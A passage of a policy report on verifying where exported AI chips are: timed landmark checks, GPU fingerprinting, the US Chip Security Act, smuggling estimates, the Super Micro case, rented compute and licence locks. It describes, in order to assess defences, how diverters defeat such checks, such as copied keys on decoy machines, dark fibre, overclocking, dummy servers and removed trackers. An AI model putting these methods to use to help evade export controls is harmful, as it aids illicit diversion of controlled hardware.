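Building the controls into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, older chips would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Embedded off-switches would face the same delay because they also have to be built into new chips.

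## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can prove that it is near a server at a known place by answering a message faster than a distant chip could. If the server is in Singapore and the answer comes quickly enough, the chip cannot be in mainland China. But a slow answer or no answer reveals very little about where the chip is, and a quick answer is proof only if the chip itself sent it.

### Timing a reply

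Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that the H100 it allowed Nvidia to sell to the company in Kuala Lumpur is still in Malaysia. The regulator has a server in Singapore, about 310 km away. Researchers call a server used this way a **landmark**. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark generates a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
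3. The landmark stops the clock and tests the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

As with attestation, the new random number rules out replies prepared in advance. The signal has to travel out and back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds (ms):

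½ × 0.010 s × 300,000 km/s = 1,500 km

Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which cuts the limit from 1,500 km to about 1,000 km. A cautious regulator would still use 1,500 km, because a determined owner could build a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A signal travelling at the speed of light would need about 13 ms to get there and back, so any faster reply rules out Hainan and the mainland beyond it. The chip in Kuala Lumpur should easily reply in time, because the round trip through a straight fibre would take about 3 ms, leaving 10 ms for winding cables, network equipment and the signing itself.

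Satellite positioning would be far more precise, but it is easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares three families of methods:

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chip works out its own position, for example by GPS | 3–100 m | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, which may not reach indoors |
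| The chip reports nearby phone masts or wifi routers | 50–500 m in cities | It usually needs an added antenna and relies on insecure networks |
| The chip answers timed messages | 10–1,000 km | It needs landmarks in the right places |

IAPS considers the first two methods adequate only when a chip's owner is very worried about being caught. Timing locates a chip less precisely, but export rules mostly depend on which country the chip is in.

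### Why a slow reply proves nothing

The company can delay a chip's reply, but it cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen therefore can't appear to be next to Singapore, but a chip in Kuala Lumpur could easily appear to be as far from Singapore as Shenzhen is. The regulator has to require the owner to produce a fast reply at regular intervals or explain why the chip failed to.

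The regulator could also weaken the test by assuming normal internet speeds. Suppose ordinary traffic takes 20 ms to go 1,000 km and back, so the regulator treats a 20 ms reply as proof that the chip is within 1,000 km. IAPS warns that an owner could use dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries nobody else's traffic and avoids the usual congestion and detours. Over a direct dark fibre, a chip 2,000 km away could reply in the same 20 ms. Calculating the distance from the speed of light prevents this trick but gives a larger circle in which the chip could be.

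With several landmarks, the regulator can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must lie where they all overlap. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on rented machines. They first timed signals between a machine in Sofia and 30 reference points. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and eight other cities, but not Reykjavik.

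They got a much better result for an Nvidia B200, using a public network of measurement devices with published positions. Of the 169 devices that responded, they discarded one because its round-trip time was impossibly short for its registered location. Measurements from the other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 ms, which puts the chip within 79 km of that device if the signal travelled at the speed of light in fibre, or within about 118 km at the speed of light in a vacuum.

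They used almost as many devices (167) to locate an older V100, but could place it only to within 270 km of its declared site because the closest usable device was farther away. A few devices near the data centres therefore help more than hundreds spread around the world.

The discarded reading also shows that the regulator has to know where its own landmark servers are. If a server registered in Singapore were actually in Guangzhou, a smuggled chip next to it would pass the location check. Volunteers' devices are fine for research, but an export regulator would need servers that nobody could secretly move or tamper with.

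Data centres near a border are harder to check. If one is 150 km from China, a landmark beside it has to receive the reply within 1 ms to rule out a chip across the border. That 1 ms includes the time the chip takes to sign the reply. If signing took 5 ms, the chip would fail the test even if it were in the next room, unless the regulator subtracted those 5 ms. But then an owner who found a way to make the chip sign in 2 ms would gain 3 ms, enough to move it 450 km.

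### Who is answering?

The landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the chip's private key. If the company copied the key to a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer could sign every random number on time while the H100 ran in Shenzhen. One such decoy could hold the keys of thousands of chips.

A decoy without the key would have to pass each random number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the added delay would expose it. The check therefore works only if the key cannot be extracted from the chip, even by physical attacks that Nvidia does not promise to stop.

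Each H100 has a different key, so faking many locations would be expensive unless someone obtained the keys in bulk. Altered firmware could also be a problem if it could make the chip sign messages on request, though it would not change the chip's distance from Singapore.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between them, even within one model. An owner can't easily copy these differences, unlike a number stored in the chip.

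The program makes the chip's processing units compete to update a shared counter. An H200, the H100's successor, has 132 of these units working in parallel. Each one repeatedly tries to read the counter and add one to it. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip, so the values they read form a fingerprint. The regulator also supplies a number, called a seed, that sets small random delays in this process. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so the owner cannot reuse an earlier answer.

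Before selling a chip, the maker would run the program on it with many seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds, time the answer, and compare the returned fingerprint with the stored one.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For every chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks. Matching each check to the closest stored fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from each pair of checks raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5%.

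Finding the right chip among 24 is much easier than among 100,000. A regulator would also have a different task, because it would already know which chip should be responding and would have to decide whether the fingerprint was close enough. Fingerprints from the same chip were usually similar, but a few varied widely, so a strict limit would reject some genuine chips, while a loose one might accept a different chip.

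Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay tested a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a chip takes to reach memory, and found that it barely changed during six hours at full load on a gaming card. That is somewhat encouraging, but they compared the card only with a different model, so they haven't shown that the method can tell two H100s apart.

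Timing is a more serious problem. Each of Tee and Happel's runs takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark has to subtract that time to learn how far the signal travelled. If the owner made the program run just 1% faster, the reply would arrive 29 ms early:

½ × 0.029 s × 300,000 km/s = 4,350 km

That is roughly the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing. Tee and Happel acknowledge the danger and mention overclocking, or running a chip above its normal speed, as one way to gain time. To keep the error below 1,000 km, the regulator would have to know the running time to within 6.7 ms, or 0.23%. A much shorter program would help more.

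The fingerprint has to be part of the timed reply. If the verifier checked location with a quick signature and identity with a separate, slow fingerprint, a decoy in Kuala Lumpur with a stolen key could sign at once, forward the seed to the real chip in Shenzhen, and return the fingerprint a few seconds later.

The method would also add work at the factory. If each seed needed eight runs, as in the experiment, a chip checked weekly for three years would need about an hour of recording before sale, and a chip checked daily would need about seven hours. The stored fingerprints would have to stay secret, because anyone who copied the database could give a decoy the right answers for every chip in it. That would bring back the class break that individual fingerprints were meant to avoid.

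Nobody has yet ruled out that an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to predict its fingerprint. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different programs, so that an owner who had defeated all the known ones would still have to worry about new ones.

### What the checks would give investigators

Even an imperfect check can help inspectors decide where to look. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged tracking methods on whether a regulator could verify the result, how accurate and secure the method was, and how easily the regulator could repeat it. CSET rated timed checks and physical inspections highest. It found timed checks more robust than other ways of locating chips, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections, or having owners mail chips in. It also found them cheaper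 than inspections and easier to extend to more chips.

CSET therefore recommends a central system of timed checks, with inspections to follow up on suspicious results. The inspections are necessary because many alarms could be false. Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 exported chips and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them. If all the smuggled chips stop responding, and 1% of the others miss a check because of repairs or network faults, the regulator gets 1,990 alarms, of which 990 are false.

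The pattern of alarms would help to distinguish the two. If 400 of one buyer's 500 chips stopped responding in the same week, a broken cable or a theft would be far more likely than 400 separate faults, and a visit could show which had happened. The last valid reply would show roughly when the chips disappeared, and sales records would show who bought them. IAPS expects such evidence to also expose the shell companies and shippers involved.

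CSET wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even after several resales. This could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Otherwise, each seller could claim that the chip had become the next owner's responsibility. CSET also proposes that a certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. If Nvidia ran them, for example, it would be gathering evidence against its own customers.

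Under CSET's plan, companies would first choose and test their own methods. The Bureau could then require whichever worked best, or leave the choice open. CSET concludes that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. For example, the checks depend on a secret key, so a regulator that trusted the replies too much could overlook the smugglers with the best laboratories.

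### How many servers, and how much money?

Estimates of the cost differ, probably in large part because the systems have to do different things. IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

IAPS separates the narrow question of whether a chip is outside a restricted country from the general question of where it is. Answering the narrow question takes few landmarks if the chips are far from the country's border. The server in Singapore could also cover a data centre in Jakarta, about 900 km away. A signal would take 9 ms to travel there and back over a direct fibre, 4 ms under the 13 ms limit, although a roundabout cable route could use up that margin. A data centre close to China would need its own landmark. Locating any chip anywhere would take a dense worldwide network,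 like the one that located the B200.

CSET's design also includes work that software cannot do, such as inspecting data centres and tracking resales. If each visit to a data centre costs $10,000, two hundred visits a year would cost $2 million, twice the amount IAPS gives for several years of timed checks. Spread over 500,000 chips, that is $4 per chip per year, a tiny sum for hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Governments are unlikely to adopt or reject the system because of what the landmarks cost.

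### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring location checks by law. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version includes the Chip Security Act, which would require the checks. Support had grown after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about chips reaching China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. As of 9 December the bill had not received final passage.

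The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered in June, contains a detailed version of the act. Negotiators may have changed some details since then. The June version covers data-centre AI chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Each must have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether the chip has illegally gone to a country under a US arms embargo or another country that the Commerce Department names.

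Despite the name, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The department could accept any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
- statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department trusts, that it can account for all its chips
- timed checks through a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware
- another method, or a combination, that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

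The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept a statement from a large American cloud company while requiring timed replies from an unknown reseller. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require companies to report chips that fail a check or show signs of tampering.

| Time after the act becomes law | What the June version requires of the Commerce Department |
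|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and make the mechanisms compulsory |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Assess whether the mechanisms need strengthening |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require stronger mechanisms if it considers them appropriate |

If the act became law at the end of 2026, the first rules would be due by the end of 2027, and stronger ones could take until the end of 2030 even if they came from the first assessment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises these long deadlines. Rehman also objects that the committee's March version called for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random, and the June version kept the word. An owner who knew the date of an audit could bring the missing chips back for the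 day.

### Why the act does not create a licence lock

A chip that failed a check under this act would keep computing. IAPS describes how a regulator could go further by "region locking" a chip, so that it stopped or slowed down when nobody could verify its location. The June version of the act does not direct the Commerce Department to require anything that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofenced chip would work only inside an approved area. The June version also does not direct the department to require location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware.

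The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the bill, and its defence of it, *The Chip Security Act*, claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June wording prevents the department from treating this act as an order to require them, but does not ban them outright. Another clause leaves the department's powers under other laws unchanged. Anyone who wanted a licence lock would still have to find the authority for it outside this act.

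An earlier Senate version gave critics more reason to worry because it told officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law saw this as a step towards a kill switch. The June version drops that phrase but still asks the department to study ways of preventing unauthorised use.

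The Center also fears that hackers could exploit the mechanism to locate chips in sensitive American facilities or disable them. The June requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, but a manufacturer might well ship the same firmware everywhere. The risk depends heavily on the design. An attacker could do much less with a program that only signs random numbers than with one that can turn a chip off, but even the simpler program adds code that could contain a bug.

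### Can the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review. They never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark.

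Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral, but other evidence supports it. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* mentions a demonstration of timed checks on H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia has said its chips can already gather the necessary data. The H100 can already sign a random number for attestation, so the basic check needs little new on the chip.

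Software that collects location data for a cooperative customer is far from an enforcement system. A data-centre operator tracking its own chips has no reason to falsify the results, but a smuggler does, and can also leave the software off. Nvidia's software would help a regulator only if someone required owners to run it and treated a long period without reports as a reason to investigate. The industry association could therefore be right that the full system is untested, even if Nvidia's engineers are right that they can build their part.

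Another objection is that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that chips sit inside servers, often in complicated or opaque facilities. A weekly timed check avoids some of this difficulty, because the chip answers and nobody has to follow it continuously. But chips in a data centre cut off from the internet for security could not answer a landmark outside, so the data centre would need inspections or a trusted landmark inside the building.

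Foreign buyers who accept the checks might get easier access to chips in return. The June version asks the Commerce Department to recommend where it could relax export rules for chips that have the mechanisms. The department could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and foreign chips without such controls were plentiful. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

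The annual assessments would also have to estimate the cost of tampering with the mechanisms, disabling them or getting around them at scale. For timed checks, the most useful number would be the cost of extracting each key after the first.

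## What can one country's controls not reach?

The United States can set conditions on the chips that Nvidia sells, but it cannot seize a chip in Shenzhen or build controls into one that Huawei designs. Ansari points out that export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and keep barred companies from renting the same computing power. The rules themselves don't give officials these abilities. A control on the chip could help detect diversion, but it would do much less about rented chips and nothing about chips that Huawei makes without it.

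### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. According to the paper, smugglers had taken chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one H100. At the central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

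Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. The researchers reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected.

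The estimated total depends heavily on the guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Suppose investigators had correctly identified 100,000 smuggled chips. The true total would be 1 million if they detect 10% of all smuggling, 400,000 if they detect 25%, and 125,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI considers that whole range plausible.

The other method multiplies the number of resellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 resellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a central estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

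Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI converted the results to H100-equivalents for comparison:

| Period | Earlier estimate (90% interval) | Epoch AI (90% interval) |
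|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), from ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), from ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The rough agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted part of the CNAS model. Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although trade statistics can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

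### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far involves servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged one of its co-founders, a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the scheme worked like this:

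1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers with Nvidia chips and claimed that it would use them itself.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan.
3. The servers then went to the Southeast Asian company.
4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

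Super Micro's own compliance staff became suspicious, held up shipments and began audits. The defendants allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases for data-centre space. They also filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker and another man using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025.

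A timed location check would have been much harder to fool, because a dummy server has no chip to sign the reply. The check might have raised an alarm within weeks of the first shipment, but the chips would already have been in China, and only a working lock could have stopped them from computing.

In December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth person, a Chinese businessman, to the case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the scheme served Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the businessman's companies allegedly hid who was ordering the servers, and that another of his firms develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and no court has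 yet tested the charges.

US authorities arrested the co-founder and the broker in California, but the Taiwan manager and the Chinese businessman are still at large. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison, which should deter anyone who lives in the United States or hopes to visit. It deters a reseller in Shenzhen much less, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI.

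The new indictment also raises the possibility that the smuggling estimate counts some chips twice. Epoch AI counted Megaspeed separately from the Super Micro case, at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. It got that figure by comparing the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported with the 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. If all the missing chips were also among the Super Micro servers, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000. The overlap may be much smaller, since reporting suggests that Megaspeed mainly used other suppliers.

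Defendants have admitted to far smaller amounts. A plea deal in the case of Hao Global, a company, covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. But many cases probably never come to court. CNAS (2025) found that the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that the diversion it found was almost certainly less than the true amount.

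### Hidden trackers

Smugglers also look for checks that they only suspect are there. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly put location trackers in some server shipments that they thought were likely to end up in China. Some trackers were on the boxes, and others were inside the packaging or the servers themselves. One person in the trade told Reuters they had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. According to court papers from a smuggling case, one alleged conspirator told another to search servers carefully for trackers.

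These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and they don't show how many trackers the resellers missed. But they fit the same pattern as the dummy servers, which is that diverters spend time and money on defeating a check once they know about it.

A tracker is easy to defeat because it is a separate device that can be removed without affecting the server. A location check that uses the chip's own identity key has no separate part to remove. The smuggler's easiest response to the check is to keep the chip offline, so the regulator learns when contact stopped but not where the chip went. A tracker that nobody finds can still report an address in China. The two would therefore work better together than alone, especially if the location check covered every chip and officials reserved trackers for suspicious buyers.

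### Chips made in China

US controls cannot reach chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. Huawei's Ascend accelerators are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. The newest and most powerful, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Going by published specifications, it also expects Nvidia's best chip to have about 17.5 times the performance of Huawei's best by 2027.

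Huawei would need to make about 1.3 million Ascend 950s, each counted as half an H100, to match Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Smuggling is therefore a serious source of supply for China, even though smuggled chips are a small part of the world market.

Huawei's difficulty is partly in manufacturing. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is stuck at an older generation of technology because it cannot buy the best American and allied equipment. It also tested very generous assumptions about Huawei's production:

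| Year | Chips assumed | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | About 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | About 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | About 2% |

Huawei falls further behind in this calculation even though its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia makes more chips and each new generation is faster.

In 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about die production. It calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to them. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. But a finished accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the die and supply it with data quickly. Chinese companies cannot yet make enough HBM, and Epoch AI considers it the main bottleneck. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's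 by 2028.

Huawei has also obtained foreign parts through front companies. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, had a policy of not selling to Huawei, but Huawei reportedly ordered Ascend dies from it through intermediaries. By 2025 Huawei had enough of these dies and imported memory to assemble roughly 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs, an earlier model. CNAS notes that TSMC came under investigation for making chips for Huawei.

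Ordering chips through a front company is worse for hardware-level controls than smuggling finished Nvidia chips. If a smuggler diverts a locked H100, someone still has to break the lock, but an Ascend die from the same Taiwanese factory has no American lock because Huawei designed it. The November 2026 export rule tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on designers, including those in the five countries that now need licences. That could make it harder to hide behind a front company, but the checks still rely on paperwork.

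### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it. Suppose the company in Kuala Lumpur rents its H100 to a customer in Shenzhen, who connects over the internet. The chip is in Malaysia, where it should be, and it runs current firmware on a valid licence. It would pass every check described in earlier sections, except any that examined the customer or the work.

Customers can also carry their data to chips abroad. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was looking into the report. Renting chips abroad was then generally legal under US export rules.

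*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting computing power equivalent to between 670,000 and 9 million H100s. This is a rough calculation of what might be available to them, and the author concedes that their actual use is unknown. Even the low end is about as large as the central estimate for smuggling.

The United States began to restrict this in November 2026, with the rule on large data centres that serve companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule still applies to chips after their first sale. If the company in Kuala Lumpur bought its chips for local hospitals and later wanted to rent more than the threshold to Chinese firms, it could need an export licence. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies even if the current owner was not involved in the original export, and even if the American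 chips are only a small part of a foreign machine.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Countries that tolerate evasion could also face penalties, including limits on their exports to the United States (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites are exempt.

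These threats work best on a data centre that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. A company set up to serve one Chinese customer for three years has much less to lose. The rule also depends on what the seller knows. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. But a shell company can hide an owner from a cloud provider just as it can from a chip seller.

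Customers might also divide their work among data centres to stay under the threshold, which is roughly 760 H100s for a single data centre. If a Chinese company rented 700 in each of five places, it would have 3,500 without crossing the limit anywhere, provided those data centres had no other customers from the listed countries. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one, so the company couldn't openly join the five to train a single large model. It could still run separate jobs, such as answering users' questions. Ansari similarly argues that one cloud company can easily check customers' identities, but a customer it rejects can spread the work among others.

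A licence lock could close part of this gap if the regulator refused new licences to data centres that broke the rule. The regulator would still have to learn of the violation from company records or an informant, because a clock-cycle count cannot identify the customer.

### The H20 dispute

Buyers can also refuse chips that they think a foreign government controls. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to comply with US rules. China had imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, by April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for the chip. The government let sales resume in July.

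Two weeks later, on 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had such a feature. Nvidia denied the allegation and, a few days later, issued its statement rejecting back doors and kill switches. China then restricted imports of the H20 anyway, according to Epoch AI.

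Beijing had other reasons to discourage the H20, since every order Nvidia lost could go to Huawei. The dispute is weak evidence that Chinese companies themselves feared a hidden switch, but it shows that a proposal in Congress was enough to give a foreign government a public reason to turn buyers away, before any chip contained the control. Nvidia could answer that no switch existed. If the United States required a licence lock, Nvidia would have the much harder task of persuading buyers that the lock was acceptable.

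### Could attackers use the lock?

Nvidia also objects on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in the August statement that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can wipe remotely, because phone owners choose to use that feature.

The objection is strongest against chips that shut down on a remote command. Someone who stole the key for that command could shut down hospitals, banks and military systems across the world in minutes. Petrie's designs have no such command, so a thief with the regulator's key could not shut down chips whose licences were still valid.

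An attacker could instead stop the regulator from issuing new licences. If each licence lasted a week and owners had no spares, disabling the regulator's servers for a little over a week would halt every chip that ran constantly. Spare licences would let owners run their chips for longer, but they would give a smuggler who stole the chips the same extra time.

A lock creates a new risk for chip owners, even if several regulators must sign each licence and outside researchers have tested the design. Owners already depend on Nvidia's signing key, because a malicious update with a genuine signature could disable a chip today, but they can refuse or delay an update. If they refuse to renew a licence, they lose the use of the chip.

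The timed location checks that the Chip Security Act would allow carry much less of this risk, because they cannot stop a chip.

Better engineering can reduce the danger from hackers, but it can't remove the political objection. Even a perfect lock would let officials in Washington decide whether a data centre in Kuala Lumpur could operate next month. Malaysia might accept that in return for chips it could not otherwise buy, but China seems very unlikely to, given how it treated a chip with no known lock.

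### Do strict controls slow China or speed up its industry?

Critics of export controls argue that they push China to build its own chips and to need fewer of them. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, describes how the restrictions destroyed Chinese researchers' trust in American supply. For the first time, choosing other hardware became a practical decision as well as a patriotic one. Chinese developers also put more effort into efficient designs and shared their models openly, so that others could build on them cheaply. The paper's example is DeepSeek's R1, which cost less than $300,000 to develop from the company's existing V3 model.

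The Chinese government has responded as well. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes how one senior official now oversees both science policy and the group that directs money to "bottleneck technologies" such as chips. Since 2022, the state has also been building a network to pool computing power from across the country.

Supporters of strict controls point to how little hardware this effort has produced. China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including the chips it makes itself, while the United States has received 72%. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that US controls should therefore remain in place.

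The controls probably did make Chinese companies and officials try harder, but so far that effort has not produced many chips. It is hard to know how much faster or slower Huawei would have grown without them, because China was already trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips before 2022.

The effect of US export controls also depends on which products they cover. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends Chinese buyers to Huawei, which gives it money and customers to improve its software. A ban on manufacturing equipment and memory limits how many chips Huawei can sell. With both in place, Huawei has more orders than it can fill. If China solved its memory problem, the ban on Nvidia's chips would help Huawei much more. This probably won't happen soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

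A reliable licence lock would add to the demand for Huawei's chips, because smuggled Nvidia chips would stop working. Better enforcement would therefore probably help Chinese industry somewhat, but that is not a strong reason to avoid it. Huawei cannot quickly replace hundreds of thousands of H100s, and Chinese developers would have less computing power in the meantime. Huawei also has few chips to spare for other countries, so a buyer in Malaysia who dislikes an American lock has no good alternative yet.

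### What the United States sells to China now

As of December 2026, the US government allows Nvidia to sell H200s to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress most wants to keep the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, out of China.

The annual defence bill contains three measures on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, or until about mid-2028 if the period began at the end of 2026. The Chip Security Act would require the location checks or audits described earlier. The Match Act is part of lawmakers' effort to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML.

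The politics have changed quickly. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, led the lobbying that removed a similar measure from the defence bill, according to The Business Times. When lawmakers first moved to add the current measures in July 2026, China called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

If the bill becomes law, Nvidia could still sell H200s to China with the US government's permission. Each H200 has about as much computing power as two of Huawei's best chips. US officials would have to decide whether to allow sales with a lock, allow them without one, or refuse them and leave customers to buy from Huawei or smugglers.

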